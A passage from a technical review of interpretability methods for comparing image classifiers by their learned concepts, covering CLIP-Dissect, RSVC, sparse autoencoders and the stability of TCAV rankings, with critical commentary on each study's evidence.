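Average recall can hide a concept that a network misses entirely, so Gurkan and colleagues also score each concept separately. Recall alone would reward a network whose reports list the concept for every image. They use the F1 score, which also penalises false alarms:

F1 = TP / (TP + ½(FP + FN))

For the concept "car", TP is the number of images with a car and "car" in the report, FP is the number with "car" in the report but no car, and FN is the number with a car but not "car" in the report. Suppose 100 images contain a car, and the reports list "car" for 120 images, 66 of which contain one. Then TP is 66, FP is 54, FN is 34, and F1 is 66/110, or 60%.

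The three concepts with the highest F1 for each network were:

| Network | Images with 7 concepts | Images with 10 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18-Places365 | car 60.3%, food 59.3%, train 54.9% | car 65.3%, bed 60.9%, sidewalk 57.8% |
| VGG16-Places365 | house 62.5%, boat 58%, car 54.7% | track 60%, road 52.6%, grass 51.4% |
| ResNet18-ImageNet | dog 63.5%, food 59%, cat 55.9% | cat 55.2%, food 54.8%, car 54.8% |
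| VGG16-ImageNet | skyscraper 55.6%, boat 54.5%, bicycle 53.3% | dog 60.9%, bicycle 47.4%, windowpane 46.6% |

Gurkan and colleagues conclude that networks with the same training data differ significantly in the concepts they learn, and that each can outperform the other on classes that involve its strong concepts. The top concepts do differ between designs, but they also change for the same network between the two sets of images. Only 4 of the 12 top-concept entries for the 7-concept images reappear for the 10-concept images, and none of those 4 belong to the VGG16 trained on Places365.

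We should expect some of this instability when picking the best 3 of 200 scores, because a concept with few test images can get a high score by luck. If five images contain a skyscraper and the reports list "skyscraper" for five images, three correct reports give an F1 of 60% and two give 40%. The result for cars and the ResNet18 trained on Places365 is more credible, since it holds on both sets. The claim about classes also depends on whether a higher F1 for a concept goes with higher accuracy on related classes, which Gurkan and colleagues didn't test.

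### Networks with a known difference

Analysts can check a comparison method by applying it to networks whose differences they already know. *CAN* (Li, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) splits ImageNet into 550 classes of artificial objects and 450 of natural ones, and trains a ResNet50 on each part. Its interactive tool labels the units of both networks with CLIP-Dissect. The tool arranges the concepts in a tree, from general ones such as "dog" down to single breeds, and shows the share of each network's units that match each concept. Using shares instead of counts makes layers of different sizes easier to compare.

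As expected, natural concepts matched many more units in the network trained on natural objects. The more interesting differences appear where the two networks seem to agree. Both had units for underwater pictures, but these matched snorkels and oxygen masks in one network and anemone fish and sea slugs in the other. Units for "sled dog" responded to working dogs with their sleds in the network trained on artificial objects, and to huskies in residential areas in the other. The same word can therefore refer to somewhat different things in two reports, and an analyst has to look at the images it describes to notice.

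The tool also revealed a difference that affects accuracy. On images altered to cause errors, an ordinary ResNet50 was 31.79% accurate and one trained to resist such changes was 69.49% accurate. No unit in the ordinary network matched "seat" on these images, but the resistant network had units for barber chairs and rocking chairs.

Other results from the tool are harder to interpret. Compared with a ResNet50, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) had a smaller share of units for most concepts but a similar share for living things. These shares depend on the cutoff for how closely a unit must match a concept to count. Li and colleagues took their cutoff from an earlier user study of CLIP-Dissect, and suggest lowering it if a network performs well but none of its units match a concept. That is reasonable for exploring a network, but it also lets users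 adjust the cutoff until the comparison looks right. They acknowledge that sensitivity to the cutoff is a concern. They also found wrong labels, such as the names Tyson, Leo and Bailey for units that respond to dogs, probably because CLIP learned from captions with pets' names. They evaluated the tool with three user interviews, which can show whether it is pleasant to use but not whether people draw correct conclusions from it.

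### A network trained on one child's view

*Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues, 2025) includes the kind of baseline that the recall figures lack. The study tested CVCL, a network trained on the parents' speech and about 200 hours of video from a camera worn by one child between the ages of 6 and 25 months. It compared CVCL with CLIP and with a network of CVCL's design trained on ImageNet. The researchers used CLIP-Dissect to label each network's units from a list of 30,427 words, then counted how many of 200 object classes appeared among each network's labels.

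The ImageNet network and CLIP covered more than 50% of the classes, and CVCL covered slightly less than 50%. A copy of CVCL with random weights covered about 28%, which is more than half of what the trained CVCL covered. Without this baseline, CVCL's result would look much more impressive.

Ke and colleagues then tested the labels. For a class such as "rug", they took the unit that best matched the word, showed the network four pictures and checked whether the unit responded most to the rug. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. CVCL's units were right 77.8% of the time, the ImageNet network's 91.9% and CLIP's 89.8%. These results are much better evidence than coverage, but they are probably somewhat optimistic because Ke and colleagues also used these object pictures to choose the labels. Another network, trained on the same child's video without any speech, got 77.7%. This suggests that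 the difference between CVCL and the ImageNet network has more to do with the images than with the speech, but again there was only one network of each kind.

In a separate comparison using Broden's concepts, the early layers of CVCL and the ImageNet network had similar numbers of colour and texture concepts, but CVCL's deeper layers had fewer object and scene concepts. A similarity measure that uses no concept list showed the same pattern, which makes it less likely that the choice of list produced it.

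### Mammography

A general list of objects is of little use in medicine. For *Mammo-CLIP Dissect*, Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues (2025) worked with two radiologists on a list of 763 concepts, 369 about mammography and 394 ordinary words for things like materials and colours. To label the units of several networks, they replaced CLIP with Mammo-CLIP, a similar model trained on mammograms and radiology reports.

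The main comparison is between an image network trained on ImageNet and the same design after further training on mammograms. The mammography network matched more mammography concepts, as expected, but also more ordinary ones. Labels in the ImageNet network's last layer included "Shih-Tzu" and "goblet".

It's hard to know how much of this difference comes from the networks, because Salahuddin and colleagues used a different labelling model for each one. Mammo-CLIP labelled the mammography network, which is Mammo-CLIP's own image encoder. The labelling model for the ImageNet network combined that network with a text model trained on biomedical writing, and the paper doesn't describe training the two to match images with words. The label "Shih-Tzu" may reflect a poor match between these two models more than what the ImageNet network responds to in a mammogram.

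The rule for counting concepts adds to the problem. A concept counts as learned if its score reaches the average score in that layer, and comparisons use the higher of the two networks' averages as the cutoff for both. This is meant to be fair, but it works only if the scores are on the same scale. Suppose three concepts score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 for one network, and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for the other. The order and proportions are the same. But the averages are 0.4 and 0.2, so the cutoff is 0.4, and the first network counts as having learned two concepts while the second counts as having learned none.

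A follow-up study has the same difficulty. It applied the framework to an in-house ResNet101 from a project described in Norsk Regnesentral's *Trustworthy AI for breast cancer screenings (AIforScreening)*, and found weaker matches and more non-mammography concepts than in Mammo-CLIP. It attributes this to the ResNet101 never having been trained on text. But Mammo-CLIP normally supplies the labels in this framework, and if it did so here, the ResNet101 was assessed using labels from the model it was being compared with. The study also didn't measure how well the models performed on the images it used, so the weaker matches are no reason to think that the ResNet101 is worse at finding cancer.

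Salahuddin and colleagues' comparison of a network before and after fine-tuning is cleaner, because Mammo-CLIP labelled the network both times. After training to detect suspicious calcifications (calcium deposits that can be a sign of cancer), the last layer matched seven concepts for the form of calcifications, up from four. The new concepts included several benign types, such as eggshell and skin calcification. However, "amorphous calcification", which the researchers class as malignant, disappeared. An auditor would want to know about that loss if it were real.

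The labels seem to follow keywords, so the gain from four to seven could reflect a stronger response to calcifications in general, spread over more phrases that contain the word. All five top concepts for one unit contained "calcification", but a radiologist could confirm only three of them in the images that most activated the unit. Secretory calcification wasn't there, and nobody can identify a "stable" calcification from a single image, because that requires comparing images over time.

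The ordinary words on the list can be used as a rough check on this kind of error. The researchers counted 298 concepts that the mammography network learned and 465 that it missed, and 129 of the missed concepts concern mammography. By that count, the network learned 240 of the 369 mammography concepts (65%) and 58 of the 394 ordinary ones (15%). Some of the 58 may be legitimate, such as colours, but most materials and household objects can't appear in a mammogram. Some of the 240 are probably spurious too.

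### Comparing errors on images that contain a concept

An analyst can also use a shared concept to select images and then compare the classifiers' errors on them, without having to decide which filters belong to the concept. *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2021) presents an interactive tool for this. The user marks a few image patches that show the concept and a few that don't, and the tool trains a small network to find more. It then takes the full images containing the 50 highest-scoring patches and tabulates which classes each classifier confuses on them. Subtracting one table from the other shows where each classifier does better.

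Zhao and colleagues compared a ResNet101 with a DenseNet, another standard design, on the ten ImageNet classes where the ResNet101 did worst. The DenseNet did better on images with human faces and worse on images with sky. Faces matter here because many photographs of tench, a kind of fish, show a person holding one. They guessed that the two networks would complement each other and averaged their predictions. The combination was 81.8% accurate, compared with 80.0% for the DenseNet and 80.5% for the ResNet101.

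This is more practical than a count of filters, since someone choosing between two classifiers presumably cares most about their mistakes. But 50 patches spread over ten classes leave about five images per class, too few to measure a difference reliably. Sky is also more common in some of these classes, such as parachutes and castles, than in others, so a DenseNet that is bad at castles would look bad at sky unless the analyst compares castles with and without sky. The gain from averaging only weakly supports the explanation in terms of faces and sky, because averaging two classifiers often improves accuracy, whatever their errors are related to.

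## How can classifiers be compared when each has learned its own concepts?

A shared concept list can only reveal differences in the concepts it includes. If one classifier responds to hands gripping a barbell and another doesn't, a list with separate entries for "hand" and "barbell" may produce the same report for both. An analyst can instead discover concepts in each network's activations, but this yields two sets of unnamed patterns with no obvious way to match them.

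Most methods for comparing networks avoid this problem by recording both networks' activations on the same images and computing one similarity number. Suppose each network has ten concepts and their overall similarity is 0.8. This could mean that every concept has a similarity of 0.8, or that eight match perfectly and two are missing from the other network. An auditor would treat these cases very differently, and in the second case would also want to know which two are missing.

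*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) introduces RSVC, a method that gives each concept its own similarity score. RSVC extracts concepts from one network and tests how well the other network's activations predict them.

### Extracting concepts with CRAFT

RSVC uses the CRAFT procedure, which factorises the activations of image crops from one class. Fel and colleagues choose images that the classifier assigns to that class, so the set for "barbell" includes photographs it mistakes for barbells, and whatever caused the mistake can appear as a concept. They use rectangular crops because many modern classifiers are trained on such crops. An earlier method cut out irregular segments and filled the surroundings with a fixed value, which could itself affect the activations.

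For each class and each network, Kondapaneni and colleagues do the following:

1. Take 100 images that the network assigns to the class, and cut each into 16 patches of 64 × 64 pixels.
2. Enlarge the patches to the network's normal input size and record their activations in the last layer before the output.
3. Factorise the activations into ten directions.

Unlike these ResNet activations, vision transformer activations can be negative, so their directions can contain negative numbers, but their coefficients must be zero or positive.

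RSVC leaves out two of CRAFT's steps. In one of them, if the crops for a concept have no obvious theme, CRAFT takes the 10% with the highest coefficients and factorises their activations in an earlier layer, which can split the concept into simpler ones. Kondapaneni and colleagues expect that adding this step would make more of their comparisons interpretable.

The other step estimates importance. Fel and colleagues randomly vary the concept coefficients, rebuild the activations and record how the class output changes. A concept's total Sobol index is the share of the output's variance that would remain, on average, if all the other concepts were fixed:

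total Sobol index = E[Var(output | all other concepts fixed)] / Var(output)

Suppose the output is 3 × dirt + 1 × ski pants, and both coefficients vary independently by the same amount. Variance scales with the square of the weight, so the index is 9/10 for dirt and 1/10 for ski pants. A concept that affects the output only in combination with another also has an index above zero.

### Predicting one network's concepts from the other

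RSVC merges the two networks' images for a class and runs all the patches through both networks. It keeps each network's directions fixed and recomputes the coefficients, so that both networks have coefficients for the same patches. For each concept in network 1, it then fits a linear regression on the activations of network 2:

û = A₂w

Here A₂ has a row of activations for each patch, w has a weight for each activation, and û contains the predicted coefficients. If u contains the true coefficients for n patches, the regression chooses the weights that minimise

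(1/n) Σ (ûᵢ − uᵢ)² + λ Σ |wⱼ|

The first term penalises prediction errors. The second pushes most weights to zero, so the prediction relies on only a few activations. RSVC then applies the regression to new images, and the concept's similarity is the correlation between û and u. A score near 1 means that a linear combination of network 2's activations can reproduce the concept, and a score near 0 means that none can.

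Predicting one network's concepts from another's can work better in one direction than the other. A network that separates eiders from mallards could probably predict another network's "duck" concept, but a network with only a general "duck" concept might not be able to predict "eider".

Two networks can encode exactly the same features and still have concepts that match poorly, because one factorisation might combine a dog's ears and snout into a single concept while the other separates them. Kondapaneni and colleagues found that matching concepts directly, though simpler, usually gave lower similarities than the regression, which can combine any of the second network's activations.

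A low score could also mean that the concept is hard to predict from anything. As a check, the researchers predicted each concept from the activations of its own network, and these scores were much higher than those across networks. A high score between networks shows that the second network's activations contain information about the concept, but not that the network uses it.

### The pink-square test

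To test RSVC on a known difference, Kondapaneni and colleagues trained two ResNet18s on NABirds, a collection of bird photographs, after adding a small pink square to some of them. For one network, the square appeared on 70% of the photographs of common eiders, so it helped to predict that class. For the other, it appeared on half of the photographs of every class, so it did not help to predict any of them. Both networks classified about 34% of test photographs correctly, so their accuracy did not reveal the difference.

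For the comparison, every photograph of an eider had a square, but only some of the patches cut from each photograph included it, which made it possible to separate a response to the square from a response to the bird. One of the first network's concepts clearly responded to the square, and its similarity to the second network was about zero. Two other concepts, the bird's black and white pattern and the water behind it, had high similarity. So RSVC found the planted difference without marking everything else about the class as different.

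This test is about as easy as possible, because the square looks like nothing else in the photographs and the second network's training discouraged any response to it. A real shortcut, such as a ruler beside a mole, may be detectable in the activations of a classifier that hardly relies on it. RSVC could then give the ruler a high similarity score even though only one classifier bases its diagnosis on it.

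### Which differences affect the output

The researchers then compared four pairs of ordinary networks. ViT-S and ViT-L are a small and a large vision transformer. DINO and MAE are vision transformers of the same size that were first trained on unlabeled images, each by a different method, and then trained further on NABirds.

| Pair | Accuracy | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ResNet50 | 70.6%, 79.8% | ImageNet |
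| ViT-S, ViT-L | 81.3%, 85.8% | ImageNet |
| ResNet50, ViT-S | 79.8%, 81.3% | ImageNet |
| DINO, MAE | 71.2%, 71.2% | NABirds |

They plotted each concept's similarity against its importance, meaning its estimated contribution to the class output rather than its association with it. To estimate importance, they gradually raised the concept coefficients from zero to their true values, averaged the gradient of the class output along the way, and multiplied each concept's average gradient by its coefficient.

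Most concepts had a similarity above 0.6. The ResNets also had many concepts with low similarity and low importance. In every pair of models except DINO and MAE, several concepts with low or medium similarity had medium or high importance. Kondapaneni and colleagues conclude that most of the difference between models comes from concepts of medium similarity and medium importance, along with a few that are unique and important.

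Simply counting unique concepts would exaggerate the difference between two classifiers, because the count would include concepts that have no effect on the output, like "sky" in the earlier weighted-sum example.

The researchers checked this with a replacement test. One concept at a time, they swapped network 1's true coefficients for those predicted from network 2, rebuilt the activations and ran them through network 1's final layer. As a baseline, they did the same with coefficients predicted from network 1's own activations. The rebuilt activations changed more when similarity was lower. If the concept was important, the class outputs changed too, and the predicted label was more likely to differ. For unimportant concepts, the outputs barely changed.

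This test gives much better evidence than a list of unmatched concepts, because it connects the differences to the classifier's output. But it shows only how network 1 would behave with a poor copy of one of its concepts. Network 2 may recognise the same objects well in another way, so the test can't show that the missing concept causes network 2 to make more mistakes. To show that, an analyst would have to compare the two networks' errors on images with and without the concept.

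### The barbell example

One of ResNet50's concepts for the class "barbell" responds mainly to hands and arms lifting a barbell. The regression from ViT-S predicted this concept poorly, giving coefficients that were too high for patches of weight plates and gym equipment and too low for patches with hands, people and squat racks. Kondapaneni and colleagues infer that ViT-S doesn't represent hands lifting weights as a distinct concept.

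An analyst who looked only at each concept's top images might have missed this. The regression minimises squared errors, which favours accuracy on the largest coefficients, so the patches with the highest predicted coefficients can be the same as those with the highest true ones. Here is an invented example with eight patches.

| Patch | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
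| True coefficient | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted coefficient | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The top two patches are identical, but the correlation over all eight is −0.12. A report that shows only the top examples of each concept would suggest that the networks agree. RSVC therefore shows three sets of patches: those with the highest true coefficients, those where the prediction is much too high, and those where it is much too low.

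People still have to name the difference. Kondapaneni and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o to describe the top patches and the over-predicted ones for the barbell concept and five others, and its descriptions were similar to their own. This is some evidence that the names aren't arbitrary. But the model judged the two sets to be semantically different in all six cases, and the researchers report no trials with two sets from the same concept. They also chose the six examples partly for being easy to interpret, so these can't show how often a low score has such a clear explanation.

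### How much difference is normal

Kondapaneni and colleagues also tested how much the random seed affects concept similarity. The average concept similarity between DINO and MAE was about 0.80. Two copies of DINO that differed only in the random seed for their training on birds averaged about 0.89. The pretraining method therefore seems to matter more than the seed, though the test used only two seeds.

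Larger changes in training had less predictable effects. In one test, a ResNet18 was trained without 169 classes of waterbirds, and then only its final layer was refitted on all the birds. This reduced its accuracy from 34% to 25%, but the number of dissimilar concepts was only slightly higher than after a change of seed. A model can therefore lose considerable accuracy while most of its concepts remain highly similar. Adding photographs of cars to the training data produced far more dissimilar concepts.

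The number of dissimilar concepts also depends on how many concepts per class the analyst asks for. Increasing this setting from 10 to 20 disproportionately added dissimilar ones. A count of a classifier's unique concepts would be misleading without this setting.

### Looking for shared concepts directly

Other methods start with what several networks share. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) looks for single units that respond at the same places in the same images. It correlates the activation maps of every unit in one network with those of every unit in another, and keeps a pair only if each unit is among the other's five closest matches. Repeating this for an image generator and several other networks typically gave about 50 shared concepts, including object parts, outlines and colours. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives further examples from pairs of image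 models at four sizes.

Matching units doesn't require a list of concepts, and the matched maps are easy to inspect. But the match depends on rank, so the most correlated pair of units always counts as a match, however weak the correlation. A unit without a match also doesn't necessarily represent a unique concept, since the other network might spread the same concept over several units.

Universal sparse autoencoders avoid the restriction to single units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns many directions and describes each set of activations as a combination of only a few of them. Training adjusts the directions so that these combinations closely match the original activations. Each direction is a candidate concept.

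Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, train one list for three networks at once. Each network has its own encoder, which turns activations into concept coefficients, and its own decoder, which turns coefficients back into activations. In each training step, the method picks one network at random, encodes its activations and uses the result to rebuild the activations of all three. If Z contains the coefficients from the chosen network, and Aⱼ and Dⱼ are the activations and decoder of network j, the error to minimise is

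Σⱼ ‖Aⱼ − ZDⱼ‖

This forces the same coefficient to stand for corresponding patterns in all three networks, so the analyst doesn't have to match concepts afterwards.

The researchers applied this to a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet images, to DINOv2, which was trained without labels, and to SigLIP, which was trained to match images with text. Only the first is an image classifier. They scored each of 6,144 concepts from 0 to 1 by how evenly its activations were divided among the three networks. A concept scores 1 if it is active equally often in all three, about 0.63 if it is split evenly between two, and 0 if it is active in only one. More than 1,000 concepts scored close to 1, and another group clustered around 0.6. Very few were active in only one network. Those active only in DINOv2 included converging perspective lines and tilted views, which an analyst writing a concept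 list might well have left out.

Concepts can be active equally often in different networks but on different images, so measuring whether their activations coincide is a stricter test. Among the 1,000 strongest concepts in each network, only 27% to 34% of activations, on average, coincided with activations in both other networks. This suggests considerably less agreement than the first measure.

Thasarathan and colleagues also report that concepts that are active together more often are more important, with a correlation of 0.63. I'd be wary of this result, because

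 both measures rise with how often a concept is active. Their measure of importance is the concept's share in rebuilding the activations, and it grows with the concept's average coefficient. It also doesn't measure any effect on a class output.

### Unstable dictionaries

Only 23% to 38% of the universal concepts closely matched a concept from an autoencoder trained on one of the networks alone. Thasarathan and colleagues take this as a sign that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses. But two autoencoders trained separately on the same network may also find different concepts.

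Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained sparse autoencoders four times on the same activations and changed only the random seed. They paired up the directions from two runs as well as possible and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs, where 1 means that the runs found identical directions. For DINOv2, they got these results:

| Method | Stability | Variation in activations explained |
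|---|---|---|
| Standard sparse autoencoder (TopK) | 0.542 | 89.5% |
| Semi-non-negative factorisation | 0.925 | 67.4% |
| Convex non-negative factorisation | 0.933 | 55.5% |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 0.927 | 89.3% |

Fel and colleagues suggest a rough reading of the 0.54 average, in which half the concepts survive a rerun and half are new. It could equally mean that nearly every concept changes somewhat. Either way, an analyst who compares classifiers by training one standard autoencoder on each can't tell whether a concept is missing because of the classifier or the seed.

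RSVC is less affected by this problem. It uses non-negative factorisation, which is more stable, and it predicts concepts from the second network's activations without using that network's extracted concepts. Its results still depend on the choice of concepts in the first network.

The archetypal remedy requires each direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. If the only activations were (1, 0) and (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) would be allowed and (1, −1) would not. Averaging over millions of activations is impractical, so the method first summarises them as 32,000 cluster centres. The relaxed version also allows small deviations from the averages, which lets it rebuild the activations almost as well as the standard autoencoder does.

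Some of the gain in stability may come from where the directions start. In the published pseudocode, each direction starts at a cluster centre, so runs that share centres would also start with the same directions.

A stable method can still be wrong, since it can make the same mistake every time. To test correctness, Fel and colleagues built collages of four objects and checked whether single concepts could detect each object. Across four networks, the relaxed archetypal autoencoder was about 94% to 96% accurate, and the standard autoencoder 81% to 83%. The objects came from sets of 9 to 20, so always answering "absent" would be right 56% to 80% of the time. The standard autoencoder's result is therefore much weaker than it looks, and the archetypal one's advantage is substantial.

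### Concepts common to 162 models

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied far more networks, 162 vision models in all. For each model, they computed how similar its activations were for every pair of 22,248 object photographs, rather than comparing activations directly between models. They then factorised these similarities into 50 dimensions, each with a score for every photograph. A dimension's universality is its average match with the corresponding dimensions of the other models, corrected for chance.

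Universality scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, and most models had both widely shared and model-specific dimensions. Architecture type had no statistically significant effect on universality among 64 models trained to classify ImageNet. Universality was also unrelated to accuracy across the 101 models with an ImageNet accuracy figure.

The researchers then showed people the 64 highest-scoring photographs for each of 1,059 dimensions and asked what each set had in common. The raters found no interpretable theme for 78% of dimensions in the least universal group, compared with 4% in the most universal group. This makes it hard to explain in words how two classifiers differ, because the dimensions that set a model apart are mostly ones people can't name.

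Removing these dimensions damaged the reconstruction of a model's similarities about as much as removing universal ones. The correlation between universality and this kind of importance was close to zero, unlike the 0.63 that Thasarathan and colleagues found with a different measure. Neither study measured importance to a class label, so it is unclear how much the unnamed dimensions affect a classifier's decisions. The raters saw only the top photographs for each dimension. Some of the dimensions they couldn't name might make more sense, as the barbell concept did, when shown next to the photographs where another model's prediction is too high or too low.

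## Does the ranking stay the same when the analysis is repeated?

Concept-Aware Explainability has no random step, so running it twice on the same classifier, photograph and probe images produces identical reports. This doesn't make the ranking reliable, because different pictures of sand or a different layer could produce a different order for the same classifier. With TCAV, the order can change even when the concept pictures stay the same, because each concept activation vector (CAV) also depends on a random sample of other images. A rank is therefore an estimate, and it helps to know how much each of these factors can change it.

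### The random images behind a CAV

Each new set of random pictures gives a slightly different CAV, and therefore a different TCAV score. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, worked out how this variation depends on N, the number of random pictures, when the concept pictures stay the same. They add up the variances of all the CAV's entries and prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that for large N

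Var(CAV) ≈ C/N

where C is a constant that depends on things like the layer. Ten times as many random pictures should cut the variance to a tenth.

They then tested this on several kinds of model. For a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, they varied N from 10 to 300, computed 50 CAVs at each value, and fitted a curve of the form a/N + b to the variance. If the variance fell exactly as 1/N, b would be zero and the variance would shrink 30-fold over this range. Their fitted curves for one intermediate layer imply the following:

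| Way of computing the CAV | Variance at N = 10 | Variance at N = 300 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.73 | 0.03 | 21-fold |
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.13 | 7-fold |
| Hinge loss | 0.79 | 0.50 | 1.6-fold |

The difference-of-means method subtracts the average activations of the random pictures from those of the concept pictures. The other two methods train a linear classifier. Wenkmann and Garreau describe the decline as roughly 1/N for all three, which seems to overstate it for hinge loss, the default in the original TCAV code. The theorem concerns large N, and 300 may not be large enough for it to apply to hinge loss.

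Adding random pictures stabilizes the TCAV score less than it stabilizes the CAV. The score's variance falls at first and then often levels off. With logistic regression, the fitted curve for the same layer implies that increasing the number of random pictures from 50 to 300 lowers the standard deviation from about 0.046 to 0.038, a reduction of less than a fifth.

The cause is the yes-or-no vote, because an image whose sensitivity is close to zero can change its vote after a tiny change in the CAV. Suppose the estimated sensitivity of one image varies from run to run around a true value μ, with standard deviation σ/√N. If the variation is normal, the probability of a positive vote is

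P(S > 0) = Φ(√N μ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If μ is zero, the probability is 1/2 however large N is. If μ is 0.02σ, the vote is wrong in 42% of runs with 100 random pictures, and still wrong in 16% of runs with 2,500. Most borderline images would settle eventually, but possibly only at values of N far beyond those in the experiments.

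Every image in a run shares the same CAV, so borderline votes also don't cancel out as independent coin flips would. In a class of 100 images with 10 borderline votes, the score's standard deviation would be about 0.016 if those votes were independent, fair coin flips. If they all flipped together, the score would jump between two values 0.1 apart, and the standard deviation would be 0.05.

### How often two concepts swap places

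Suppose two concepts score 0.70 and 0.66, each with an independent normal standard error of 0.05, which is close to the ResNet50 figures. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.05² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.071

so the gap of 0.04 is only 0.57 standard errors. If 0.70 and 0.66 were the true means, the order would reverse in about 29% of repeats. If each score were instead the average of ten runs, its standard error would be 0.05/√10 ≈ 0.016, and the order would reverse in about 4% of repeats.

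The usual advice is to average several runs, as Kim and colleagues recommended when they introduced TCAV. They also proposed a t-test for whether a concept's scores differ from those of random directions. Both concepts in the example could easily pass this test while their order remained in doubt, so an analyst who wants to claim that one concept ranks above another has to test the difference between their scores.

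Using the same random pictures for both concepts in each run may help. If the two concepts' errors then had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference would fall from 0.071 to 0.05, and the order would reverse in 21% of single-run repeats instead of 29%. The correlation could also be close to zero, but the analyst can check this without extra runs.

### Graded votes

Schnoor and colleagues try to fix the vote itself. Their method, α-TCAV, divides each image's sensitivity by its standard deviation across CAVs, τ, and turns the result into a number between 0 and 1:

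α-TCAV score = (1/m) Σ Φ(κ S(xᵢ)/τᵢ)

Here m is the number of images in the class, and κ sets how sharp each vote is. A very large κ gives the ordinary TCAV score. With κ = 1, each vote is the probability that the image's true sensitivity is positive, assuming normally distributed errors and no prior expectation about that sensitivity.

The five invented zebra photographs from earlier have sensitivities to stripes of 0.8, 0.3, 0.1, 0.02 and −0.9, so the ordinary score is 0.8. If τ is 0.1 for each photograph, the graded votes are about 1, 1, 0.84, 0.58 and 0, which average 0.68. If a new CAV changed the fourth sensitivity from 0.02 to −0.02, the ordinary score would drop to 0.6, but the graded score only to 0.65.

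Schnoor and colleagues also derive a second setting, κ = 1/√(s − 1), which gives the same expected score as averaging over s runs but needs only one CAV. Under their model, its variance is never larger than the average's, and is about a third smaller for an image with zero true sensitivity. They tested both settings on a bird classifier with ten visual attributes and ten species, drawing 250 sets of images for each combination. The second setting had the lowest variance and closely matched the average over five runs, while ordinary TCAV had the highest variance.

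A ranking depends on the gaps between concepts as well as the noise, and graded votes shrink both because they pull scores towards 0.5. Under the same normal model, for an image with a sensitivity near zero, κ = 1 reduces the noise by 42% and the gaps by 29%. The ratio of gap to noise therefore improves by about 22%, which is useful but much smaller than the fall in variance.

In the bird tests, the graded scores ranked the concepts almost exactly as their yes-or-no counterparts did. This is reassuring for anyone who has already published TCAV rankings. But readers of a ranked report need to know how often the same method would give a different ranking on a new sample, which a comparison between two methods doesn't measure.

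Given a fixed number of random pictures, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing them among many runs with a modest N and averaging the TCAV scores, whereas Schnoor and colleagues recommend using all of them for one CAV, with graded votes. Schnoor and colleagues point out that splitting the pictures makes each CAV noisier. An image's vote that would be correct 98% of the time with the full sample would be correct only 84% of the time with a quarter of it, so the averaged score is biased towards 0.5.

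The argument is convincing in theory, but its guarantee assumes that the analyst knows how much the CAV varies, and in practice the analyst has to estimate this from the same data. With ordinary TCAV software, several runs are still clearly better than one. Either way, the analyst needs some estimate of the variation, because a score without one can't support a ranking.

### A different probe dataset

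The choice of concept pictures can change a report far more than the random pictures do. Averaging a thousand runs with the same collection of concept pictures would give a very precise score for that collection, but it would not account for the effect of choosing that collection.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, explained one ResNet18 trained on Places365 with two different probe datasets. ADE20k has 19,733 images and Pascal has 10,103, and both are part of Broden. In the first experiment, they fitted a weighted sum of concept labels to imitate the classifier's output for each scene, then listed the concepts with the largest weights. Here are four of the ten scenes they present:

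| Scene | Top concepts with ADE20k | Top concepts with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| tree farm | tree, hedge, land, path, pole | tree, tent, sheep, mountain, rock |

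The classifier is the same in both columns, but eight of the ten pairs of lists share exactly one concept name and the other two share none.

The second experiment used Network Dissection to label single filters. Of the 123 filters that passed the method's threshold on both datasets, about half got very different labels from the two (60 according to the main text, 69 according to the appendix). Filter 239, for example, was labeled a pool table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal.

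A filter might respond to both pool tables and horses, but Ramaswamy and colleagues mostly reject this explanation because only 7 of the 69 filters passed the threshold for both of their labels. However, a filter that detects both things could fail this check simply because one of them is rare. A filter counts as "on" at 0.5% of places, so if horses covered only 0.01% of ADE20k, even a filter that covered every horse would have an overlap score of at most 0.02 for "horse", below the threshold of 0.04.

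For TCAV, they fitted CAVs for 32 concepts on each dataset and compared the two directions for each concept. The average cosine similarity was about 0.08, so the two directions were nearly perpendicular, even though the CAVs on both datasets were fairly good at recognising their concepts. Some of the disagreement may be sampling noise, and comparing CAVs from two halves of ADE20k would help show how much. The experiment also compared directions rather than the resulting TCAV scores, so the weighted sums give the most direct evidence about rankings.

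The results probably differ partly because the datasets show different things. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. Some differences are only in vocabulary, such as "plant" in one dataset and "potted plant" in the other, but this can't explain why "dog" would be an important concept for classifying cornfields.

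These figures also matter for reports that use the whole of Broden, like the two for the beach, because two concepts in one report can rest on quite different kinds of picture. Pascal contributes roughly 1,200 images with dogs and ADE20k about 100, so a filter's mean score for "dog" would mostly reflect its response to Pascal's photographs. Its score for "chair" would mostly reflect its response to ADE20k's.

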